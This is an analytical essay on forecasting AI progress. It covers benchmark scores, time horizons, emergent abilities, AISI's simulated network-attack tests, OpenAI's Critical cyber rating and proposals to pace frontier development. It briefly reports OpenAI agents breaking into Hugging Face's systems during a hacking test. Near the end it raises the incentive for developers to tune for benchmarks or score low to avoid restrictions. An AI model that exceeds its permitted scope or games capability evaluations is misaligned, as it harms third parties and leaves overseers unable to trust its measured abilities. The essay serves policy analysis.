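The AI Digest survey allows a more direct comparison, because its respondents forecast AI benchmarks and also predicted when HLMI would arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark forecasts, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, but the difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it could easily be chance ($p = 0.39$).

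The two groups had fairly similar timelines. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it within 15 years. Hardly any respondents thought AGI was many decades away. People with earlier HLMI dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the actual scores fell on both sides of the overall median, so the year's results favoured neither group. A year of very fast or very slow progress might have shown a difference in accuracy between the groups.

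Even so, benchmark forecasts may be weak evidence about AGI dates, because people can agree about how fast scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median AGI date was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If both correctly forecast next year's scores, neither has a reason to change his AGI date.

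People whose AGI dates differ by decades must disagree about more than how high the scores need to go. Suppose one person thinks AGI requires a time horizon of a month of human work (about 167 hours), and another thinks it requires ten years (about 20,000 hours). The second horizon is 120 times longer, which is nearly seven doublings. Those doublings would take about 2.3 years if horizons double every 4 months, and about 4 years if they double every 7 months. For their dates to be decades apart, one of them must think the trend will slow sharply, or that AGI needs something that no time horizon measures.

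In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use METR's time horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They write that it is unclear what horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend in time horizons will accelerate, which leads to "vastly different predictions" from the same data.

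### The case for some transfer

Short-run accuracy should still be some evidence about the accuracy of AGI dates. The AI Futures Project notes that the AI Digest forecasters had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which taken naively is evidence for their dates. Benchmark accuracy is evidence if people with different AGI dates expect different scores, as the AI Digest respondents did, but it is weak evidence when the difference in expected scores is small. LEAP shows a similar link. The superforecasters expected AI to manage 8-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and they expected AGI three years earlier.

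A consistent error in short-run forecasts should also affect people's AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's median expert expected too little progress on hard programming problems. An expert who based a 2050 date on the same assumptions about the pace of progress has a reason to move it earlier. There is much less reason to move a date that depends on robots, regulation or the cost of running models.

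Results on near-term forecasts should be most informative about an AGI date when the forecaster has said which steps come before AGI. AI 2027 lists such steps, so a delay in an early one would be evidence against its superintelligence date before that date arrives. A forecast that gives only "2050" can't be checked this way because it includes no earlier steps.

More useful graded questions would cover what people like Lifland and Erdil disagree about. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to base their forecasts on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the doubling time of the uplift minus 1, so going from 1.5 times to twice normal speed is one doubling. If benchmark scores keep rising while uplift stalls, that would favour Erdil's view that the scores are a poor guide, whereas a rise in both would favour Lifland's view. But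 outsiders can't easily measure uplift, and a company's engineers may misjudge how much faster they work.

The next large test of transfer is due in 2030, when more of the XPT's questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on long-term risks. The questions include the one about Nick Bostrom's verdict on AGI, so the tournament may also produce one of the first scores for a forecast of AGI itself.

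## Capability thresholds that a smooth scale can hide

Someone who forecasts a scale correctly can still be surprised by what AI does at the next point on it. A benchmark score may rise by a few points each quarter while the uses and dangers of the models hardly change for two years and then change a great deal within a year. So a critic can accept that graded forecasts are accurate and still object that a smooth scale doesn't show what matters most for safety, which is where the thresholds are, the points at which the consequences or the right response change sharply.

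### Long chains of steps

Suppose that a job has 32 steps, that a single failure ends it, and that each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is $p^{32}$, and the average number of steps completed is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}.$$

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
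| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

An improvement from 95% to 98% would look small on a graph of accuracy per step. It increases the average number of steps completed by about half, but it raises the chance of finishing the task from one in five to more than one in two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test with this many steps, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster could have predicted the average of 22 exactly without expecting any model to take over the whole network.

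The simple formula fits these results fairly well. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a 95.3% success rate per step and a 21% chance of finishing, and an average of 22 corresponds to 97.6% and 46%. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished three times, both a little below what the formula predicts but not remarkably so. The first completion could therefore have come from roughly halving the failure rate per step, with some luck, rather than from a new kind of ability. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, the chance that all three successes in the twenty attempts were Mythos Preview's would have been about 11%.

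Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. A model may get stuck at the same point every time, or it may notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a model still fails 10% of steps on the first try but learns to catch and repair four-fifths of those failures. This raises its effective success rate per step from 90% to 98%, and its chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. A test that scored only first tries at single steps would show no improvement.

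A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. AISI points out that large jumps don't always need a new model release. But neither test has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether AI can break into a well-defended system. That threshold matters more to most organisations and presumably lies further along the scale.

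The rise in the chance of finishing is also less sudden than it looks in the table. When the failure rate per step, $\varepsilon$, is small, the chance of finishing $L$ steps is about $e^{-L\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ halves at regular intervals, the chance goes from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 halvings. A longer chain delays this rise but doesn't make it steeper. If failures halved every four months, the rise would take about a year and a half, and someone tracking the failure rate could anticipate it.

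### The success rate that a use requires

METR's 50% time horizon for Mythos Preview, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, is at least 16 hours, while its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. The same model can therefore handle two days' work or a morning's, depending on how often it has to succeed. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons in February 2026, before METR corrected its curve-fitting, were about 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14.

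Chained steps explain part of this gap. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1$$

times its 80% horizon. The measured ratios are larger, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. A model may fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones.

Many uses need a success rate well above 80%, and the headline horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview doesn't reflect performance at those rates. Extending the model's curve to 99% gives a horizon of at most about 4 minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, because a few faulty tasks could distort that end of the curve.

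How reliable a model has to be depends on what it costs to check its work and what happens if nobody does. Suppose that a task takes a person an hour, that checking the AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, and that the person redoes the task whenever the AI has failed. If $p$ is the AI's success rate and its own time costs nothing, using it saves time when

$$15 + 60(1-p) < 60,$$

which means when $p$ is above 25%. Now suppose that an unnoticed mistake would take ten hours to put right. Skipping the check is worthwhile only when

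$$600(1-p) < 15 + 60(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 97%. The AI could therefore improve from 30% to 95% while a person went on checking every attempt, and a few more points would then remove the person from the task. An employer deciding which tasks to delegate with a check could reasonably use the 50% horizon. For unsupervised work, even the 80% horizon would be far too optimistic in this example.

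Someone who can easily retry a task needs a much less reliable system. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. If failed attempts don't alert anyone, a system may cross a misuse threshold while its 50% horizon still looks too short for the task, and a safety planner who watches only the 80% horizon would react too late. If failures do alert defenders, the attacker needs a higher success rate, so systems would cross the threshold later.

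### The last missing skill

Sarma and colleagues' example of a system that beats people in 80% of domains can be made more precise. If AI does a share $s$ of some work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, five times at 80%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The last few points of the task share have more effect than all the earlier ones, because people are the bottleneck until AI can do everything. (In practice firms would rearrange the work so that people did less of the slow part, which would bring some of the gain forward.)

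The task share also doesn't show what kind of work remains. A small software change might automate the last fifth if it consists of filling in forms on an awkward website, but people could still be doing it for decades if it consists of deciding which experiments are worth running. Sarma and colleagues describe a sceptical position that today's architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. On that view, AI could do nearly all the routine work of research without bringing AGI much closer.

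Averages have the same weakness. On the ten-ability scale that put GPT-5 at 57%, a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, even though it would have to relearn its job every day. Sarma and colleagues mention long-term memory among the critical deficits that this scale revealed in current systems.

A dangerous capability can also depend on one last missing skill. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that models had broad knowledge relevant to national security but only a limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. If that is accurate, scores on knowledge tests would barely change when models gained that ability, since they already did well on those tests.

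An AGI-date question handles this better than an average does, because AGI can't arrive before the last skill it requires. But a date alone doesn't show which skill the forecaster expects to come last. A graded forecast could show this with a separate estimate for each skill, especially the weakest.

### Research that speeds up the scale

A trend in time horizons is partly a record of how fast people have been doing AI research. If AI takes over much of that research, the trend itself may speed up, and a forecaster who extends the old one will be too slow. The difference is hard to see early on. Suppose that horizons now take four months to double, and compare a steady trend with one in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

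| Time from now | Doublings on the steady trend | Doublings if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 6 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 9 | 21.9 |

The gap after one year is smaller than the measurement error on a single model's horizon. After three years it is about 13 doublings, or a factor of several thousand. Taken literally, the faster trend would produce infinitely many doublings within 40 months, so something would have to slow it down. One of the main disagreements about advanced AI is over what would slow it down and how soon.

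Sarma and colleagues describe three views of how AI will affect the pace of research. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others think the acceleration could happen inside an AI company before the public sees its products, in which case public benchmarks would show it late. A third group expects hardware, data or the need for new theoretical ideas to keep limiting progress even after AI does most of the research. Rising automation alone doesn't show which view is right, because companies may need AI to do more of the work just to maintain the current pace as further progress gets harder.

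Anthropic judges this kind of acceleration against a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. If Claude instantly completed the 26% of Anthropic's AI research that it led in August 2026, and nothing else changed, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. In October, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. The two figures are compatible because AI also speeds up research that people lead.

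METR's estimate put Anthropic close to its yardstick, but the evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic had met it. METR attributed the faster pace "mostly" to AI, so other causes may have contributed. If AI accounted for four-fifths of the extra speed, for example, it would have multiplied the pace by 1.8. A single rough estimate also can't show that the faster pace will last. A second assessment by the same method, six months or a year later, would be much better evidence than another rise in the share of research that Claude leads.

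### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

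One of their examples shows how badly people can misjudge such a jump beforehand. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers gave a plausible explanation, that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without that redesign.

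Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model must get $L$ digits right and gets each one right with probability $p$, its accuracy is about $p^L$, the same formula as for chained steps. For a five-digit answer, a steady improvement from 50% to 80% to 95% per digit raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. (The digits aren't really independent, so this is an approximation.)

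"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in capability can come from how they are measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of being required to be perfect, the jump became a smooth improvement. Testing on many more problems showed that even the small models sometimes got the whole answer right, but too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the model's top choice.

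Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because performance also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also found that a smoother measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, improved while accuracy was still near chance, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which accuracy would jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still describes the abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

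More recent experiments suggest that some jumps are real but partly random. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions. The researchers tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The two groups still appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of accuracy, so the scoring method alone can't have created them.

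Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset part of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the other scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model three times larger learned the format every time. So part of an apparent jump in knowledge on such an exam may come from the model learning the answer format.

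*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes, using simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some small ones never did. The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on. Copying those patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump recovered most of the ability.

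The largest model tested had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's number, so nobody knows how far the result applies to today's leading models. No company is likely to train its largest model 80 times to find out. If the same thing happens at that scale, a forecast made before a training run should give the probability that the model will acquire the ability, even though the outcome will be close to yes or no. The average over many possible runs would be smooth, but the company would do only one run.

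Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism helps forecasters, because a score that rises smoothly is easier to predict. But scores that jump suddenly still matter. A bank payment with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and an attack that stops at step 22 of 32 hasn't taken over the network, though it may have done damage on the way. If harm depends on getting everything right, exact-match accuracy is the more relevant measure, even though counting correct digits shows the trend better.

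### Forecasting the thresholds

Forecasters should mark the thresholds on the scale and forecast them separately, because calculating the chance of finishing a task from a predicted success rate per step magnifies errors in the prediction. On AISI's 32-step test, a predicted success rate of between 95% and 98% per step means the chance of finishing could be anywhere from 19% to 52%. A more direct question is whether any model will finish the test in at least half of ten attempts by the end of 2026. That question would have resolved as yes by May, while a question about the average number of steps completed might not have revealed the change.

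Often nobody knows where on the scale the threshold is. A forecaster can include that uncertainty as well. If $w_x$ is her probability that the threshold lies at level $x$, and $P(x,t)$ is her probability that AI will have reached that level by time $t$, then

$$\Pr[\text{threshold crossed by } t] = \sum_x w_x\,P(x,t),$$

as long as her uncertainty about the threshold is independent of her uncertainty about progress. The invented forecaster at the start gave an 85% chance to an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2028, 60% to 8 hours and 35% to 16 hours. Suppose she thinks that some danger begins at 4 hours with a probability of 0.2, at 8 hours with 0.3 and at 16 hours with 0.5. Her probability that AI will have crossed the threshold by then is

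$$0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.525.$$

A reader who disagrees can see whether the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve or about when it becomes dangerous.

A single AGI date gives none of this information. Two people who both expect AGI in 2040 may disagree by ten years about when AI will finish a network attack reliably, when employers will stop checking its work, or when it will double the pace of research. All of those could come before AGI, as the first completion of AISI's test did by most people's definitions. The complaint that graded forecasts hide thresholds therefore applies more strongly to AGI dates, because an AGI date covers only one threshold, and probably a late one.

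Forecasters can mark only the thresholds that somebody has thought of. Sarma and colleagues warn that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them. AISI likewise says that its trend in cyber horizons doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Forecasters can at least look for candidates among the tasks on which the best models still score no better than chance. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of such tasks in BIG-Bench alone and considered them the most likely places for the next jumps.

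## Which forecasts help with decisions

Suppose a government can build a safeguard against one dangerous AI capability. The safeguard takes 18 months to build, costs 1 unit, and averts a loss of 10 units if it is ready before the capability appears. The government can start now or wait for next year's budget.

A safeguard started now is ready in month 18, and one started next year is ready in month 30. The delay therefore matters only if the capability appears between those two months. (The chance that it appears within 18 months may look like the obvious figure to use, but in that case even a safeguard started today comes too late.) If $P(x,t)$ is the probability that AI has reached the dangerous level $x$ by month $t$, the expected cost of waiting is

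$$10\,\big[P(x,30) - P(x,18)\big].$$

Waiting saves at most 1, so starting now is better whenever the capability is more than 10% likely to appear in that one-year window. This threshold is usually lower, because waiting saves money only if the government later decides not to build the safeguard at all. If there is a 30% chance of that, waiting saves 0.3 on average, and starting now is better whenever the capability is more than 3% likely to appear.

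The example simplifies a lot. A late safeguard usually still prevents some harm, which makes an early start more valuable than the rule implies. But a safeguard can also have drawbacks beyond the cost of building it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safety checks on the company's Astra model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The rule also assumes that the building time and the loss are known, and that building the safeguard doesn't change when the capability arrives.

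Even so, the rule shows that a planner needs the probability that AI will cross a specific threshold in a specific window. A median date doesn't give that probability, even for the right threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of four years for the capability. One thinks the chance of it arriving is the same each month until it arrives, which puts 12% on the window. The other's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, which puts 6% on it. With the bar at 10%, the first should start now and the second should wait.

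A median AGI date is also usually about the wrong threshold. A benchmark forecast is closer to the right one, but the planner still has to decide which score is dangerous and needs forecasts for two dates.

### An AGI date and a hacking threshold

LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, after accounting for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. Spread evenly over 13 years, that is about 1.5% a year, well below either threshold. A planner who used AGI as a stand-in for every dangerous capability would have waited. Less than four months after the survey closed, OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The experts may still be right about AGI, because that forecast didn't cover when AI would become good at hacking.

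OpenAI's levels are designed to prompt action. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. The *Preparedness Framework* applies the development requirement whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

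The framework specified when OpenAI had to act but not exactly what it had to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. It also called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing the new framework, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that threshold.

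OpenAI began to respond before it was sure that Astra was at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, which included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this kind of monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In November it gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and, as CNA's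 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports, released it only to vetted customers.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The level didn't cause this pause. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI says that later tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Its High threshold was below the point of danger, but the response attached to it was wrong, because it required those safeguards only for release and the agents were running inside the company.

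### How much warning graded forecasts gave

OpenAI had acted on a graded trend once before. Between August and November 2025, its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in hacking, rose from 27% to 76%. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI also announced a programme to give vetted defenders access to stronger cyber abilities, and a council of outside security experts. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time.

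This is the clearest public case of a developer preparing for a level because of a trend, although the account is OpenAI's own and the post gave no date or probability to score. The trend was more useful for High than for Critical, because a test on which a model already scores 76% has little room to show further progress.

The December post also gave little warning. It came about two months before the first High model and nearly nine months before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. A company could tighten access rules in that time, but a safeguard that takes 18 months to build, if started on the day of the post, would have been ready about nine months after the Critical declaration.

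The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 closed early enough, more than 19 months before the Critical declaration. But its question on OpenAI's cyber level covered only a move from low to medium, and its median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was far too low. The AI Futures Project's staff came closer on Cybench, so a planner who relied on their forecasts could have had a better warning, but nobody could have told from the survey whose forecasts to trust until the results came in.

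It is harder to find a government or funder that has publicly tied a specific decision to either kind of forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can rarely learn from a forecast what difference their decision would make.

### Conditional questions

In their example, a 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Suppose the event is a major AI-assisted attack that would cost 10 units, and a safeguard costs 1. If the safeguard reduces the chance from 20% to 5%, it is worth 1.5 units, so the government should build it. If it reduces the chance only to 19%, it is worth 0.1 units, which is less than it costs, even though the original forecast is still 20%.

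Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how capabilities would develop under different investments or diplomatic agreements. An organiser could ask for the chance of a major attack by 2028 with and without a law requiring monitoring. Graded capability forecasts and AGI dates can both be conditional. For example, a question could ask what benchmark scores will be next year, or when AGI will arrive, if export controls end.

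With conditional forecasts, only one of the conditions will come true, so the organiser has to void the other question. The forecasts can also mislead. If governments pass monitoring laws mainly when attacks already look likely, a good forecaster may give a higher chance of an attack with the law than without it, even though the law makes attacks less likely. To avoid this, the organiser would need to ask about a law passed for some unrelated reason, or ask forecasters directly how much the law changes the chance of an attack.

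### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to use forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences. In the same way, an agency could write a plan for AGI by 2030 even if most of its staff expect it much later.

If the assumed loss is large enough, this argument justifies almost any preparation. If the loss in the opening example were 1,000 instead of 10, starting now would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, and no forecaster of AI can reliably tell 0.1% from 0.05%. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list the harms of preparing too much: rules that only large companies can afford to follow, barriers to open-source AI, and research that never happens. They suggest starting with investments that would help in any scenario,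 such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems.

For everything else, they recommend observable triggers for reassessment. For example, once an AI system can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, planners who had assumed that advanced AI was far off should reconsider. They advise against making the response automatic, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They also note that policy changed little when AI passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years.

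That caution makes sense for a government with many possible responses. It's less convincing for a company under commercial pressure, which may find reasons not to slow down each time it reassesses. A fixed minimum response, such as "no work on the model outside isolated environments", would leave room for judgement about everything else.

A trigger is also useful only if the time between it and the danger is longer than the time needed to respond. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, so a safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place would have been about 11 months late if work on it had begun at High.

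Graded forecasts can help planners decide where to put a trigger. Suppose a danger begins when AI reaches a 16-hour time horizon, and the safeguard takes 18 months. If horizons double every 4 months, there will be 4.5 doublings in that time, and the trigger belongs at

$$\frac{16 \text{ hours}}{2^{4.5}} \approx 42 \text{ minutes}.$$

If horizons double every 7 months, the trigger belongs at about 2.7 hours. If the faster trend held instead, a planner who chose 2.7 hours would have only about 10 months' warning. Since nobody knows which trend will hold, the planner has to choose between a trigger that may go off too early and one that may go off too late. A trigger at several weeks of work, like the one for software projects, would go off too late for this safeguard, because AI would pass the 16-hour mark first.

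### The case for AGI dates

Some decisions take so long to produce results that no benchmark forecast extends far enough ahead. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not do her most important research until the late 2030s. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature, computing facilities take a long time to procure and build, and better unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. One of LEAP's two questions on time horizons extended only to the end of 2026, and the other covered only 8-hour tasks. METR's tests may measure something quite different by 2035.

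An AGI date bears directly on these choices. On the LEAP experts' figures, a research programme that starts in 2026 and takes 13 years has about an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. The AI Digest respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. Someone who shares their view would give even a four-year programme only about a 50% chance of finishing first. That person should probably choose work that produces results quickly, and she couldn't learn this from next year's benchmark scores.

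An AGI date also condenses many beliefs into one number. Sarma and colleagues describe one group of experts who expect AGI by the early 2030s and therefore consider safety work urgent. Another group thinks AGI will require entirely new methods, expects it in the 2050s or later, and would concentrate on governing narrow uses of AI. A reader who knows only an expert's date can often guess the expert's other beliefs. The researchers add that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, which is easier with one year than with a table of probabilities.

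A single date is also easy to check, but only if the forecaster sounds more certain than they should and people agree on what AGI is. If someone says that AGI will arrive in 2027, anyone can see in 2028 whether it has. Most careful forecasters give a median, though, and a median of 2027 is not refuted if AGI hasn't arrived when 2028 begins. The better argument for dates therefore supports giving a full range, such as the LEAP experts' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

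How precise the range needs to be depends on the decision. When Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030, Sarma and colleagues thought the change had limited practical consequence for decision-makers. Three years matters little to someone deciding whether to plan for AGI in 2030 or 2050. But if a law takes three years to put in place and work on it starts at the beginning of 2026, it will be too late for AGI in 2027 and in time for AGI in 2030.

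OpenAI has moved away from planning around a single moment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company decided to learn about safety from today's systems instead of planning for theoretical future ones, a change that also suits its business. Learning from current systems works well for safeguards a company can build in a few months, but less well for an institution that takes five years to set up, because the systems it will have to deal with don't exist yet.

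### Dates for the steps before AGI

Forecasters can combine some of the advantages of graded forecasts and single AGI dates by giving dates for several milestones on the way to AGI. One is the "automated coder", Lifland and his colleagues' name for AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up its human engineers. A date for this milestone is easy to communicate and should resolve well before AGI arrives. Planners care about the milestone because AI research may speed up once AI can do nearly all the programming.

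The milestone's drawback is that no company is likely to face the choice it describes. Outsiders would have to ask the company which it would give up, and managers might answer differently from engineers. A measured milestone, such as the one in LEAP's date question about 8-hour tasks, is easier to resolve but less informative about research. The Forecasting Research Institute also put that question to the public, whose median of 2037 is nine years later than the superforecasters'. That much disagreement matters to a parliament deciding whether to start on a law now, and METR's measurements could begin to settle the disagreement within a few years.

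The most useful forecast for the decision rule would give a probability for each of several thresholds at each of several dates. A forecaster might give the automated coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 45% chance by the end of 2028 (the figures are invented), and give similar figures for an AI that can take over a well-defended network. A planner can then subtract the first figure from the second to get the chance that the coder arrives during 2028, here 25%, and compare it with the bar. She can also see whether the forecaster expects the two milestones months or years apart, and so whether the first would make a good trigger for action on the second.

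### Waiting instead of forecasting

A regulator that can stop a dangerous model has less need for accurate forecasts. If safeguards aren't ready when AI approaches a capability threshold, the regulator can make developers wait, so a bad forecast leads to a delay rather than a disaster.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for laws of this kind. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises the principles for legislation in his November essay. Under these principles, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also prevent a model from immediately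 developing its successor without human involvement.

Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps in this direction. It postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended). According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on the next one's capabilities. It based these decisions on a view about how fast AI is improving, without needing to predict a date for AGI or declare that a model had reached a particular level.

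Waiting periods this short can't replace forecasts when a safeguard takes a long time to build. A 90-day wait leaves time for more tests or tighter access, but a safeguard that takes 18 months would still need to be started more than a year earlier. A regulator that could block a model indefinitely wouldn't have this problem with the companies the law covers. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against stopping AI development altogether, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. A regulator can't make a foreign developer wait, so it would still need a forecast of what that developer will build.

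OpenAI proposed its own limits at the end of November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were enough before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. The proposal builds on an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

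A scale like this would give forecasters a clear target and let planners set a trigger at a fixed point. Perplexity alone would be a poor scale, though, because two models may predict text equally well while one of them, after further training with tools, is much better at hacking.

### How forecasts change what they predict

When decisions depend on a capability scale, developers have reasons to influence the result. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version was optimised for conversational style and differed substantially from the model Meta released. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Neither case proves that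 a score was false, but a government shouldn't base a trigger on a test that the developer can tune for or see in advance.

If a high score brings restrictions, a company may be tempted to score low or delay the ruling. Over the summer, OpenAI's monitoring used about a fifth more computing power, and a large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI declared the Critical level anyway, but a company with less money or further behind its rivals might not. OpenAI itself gives the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

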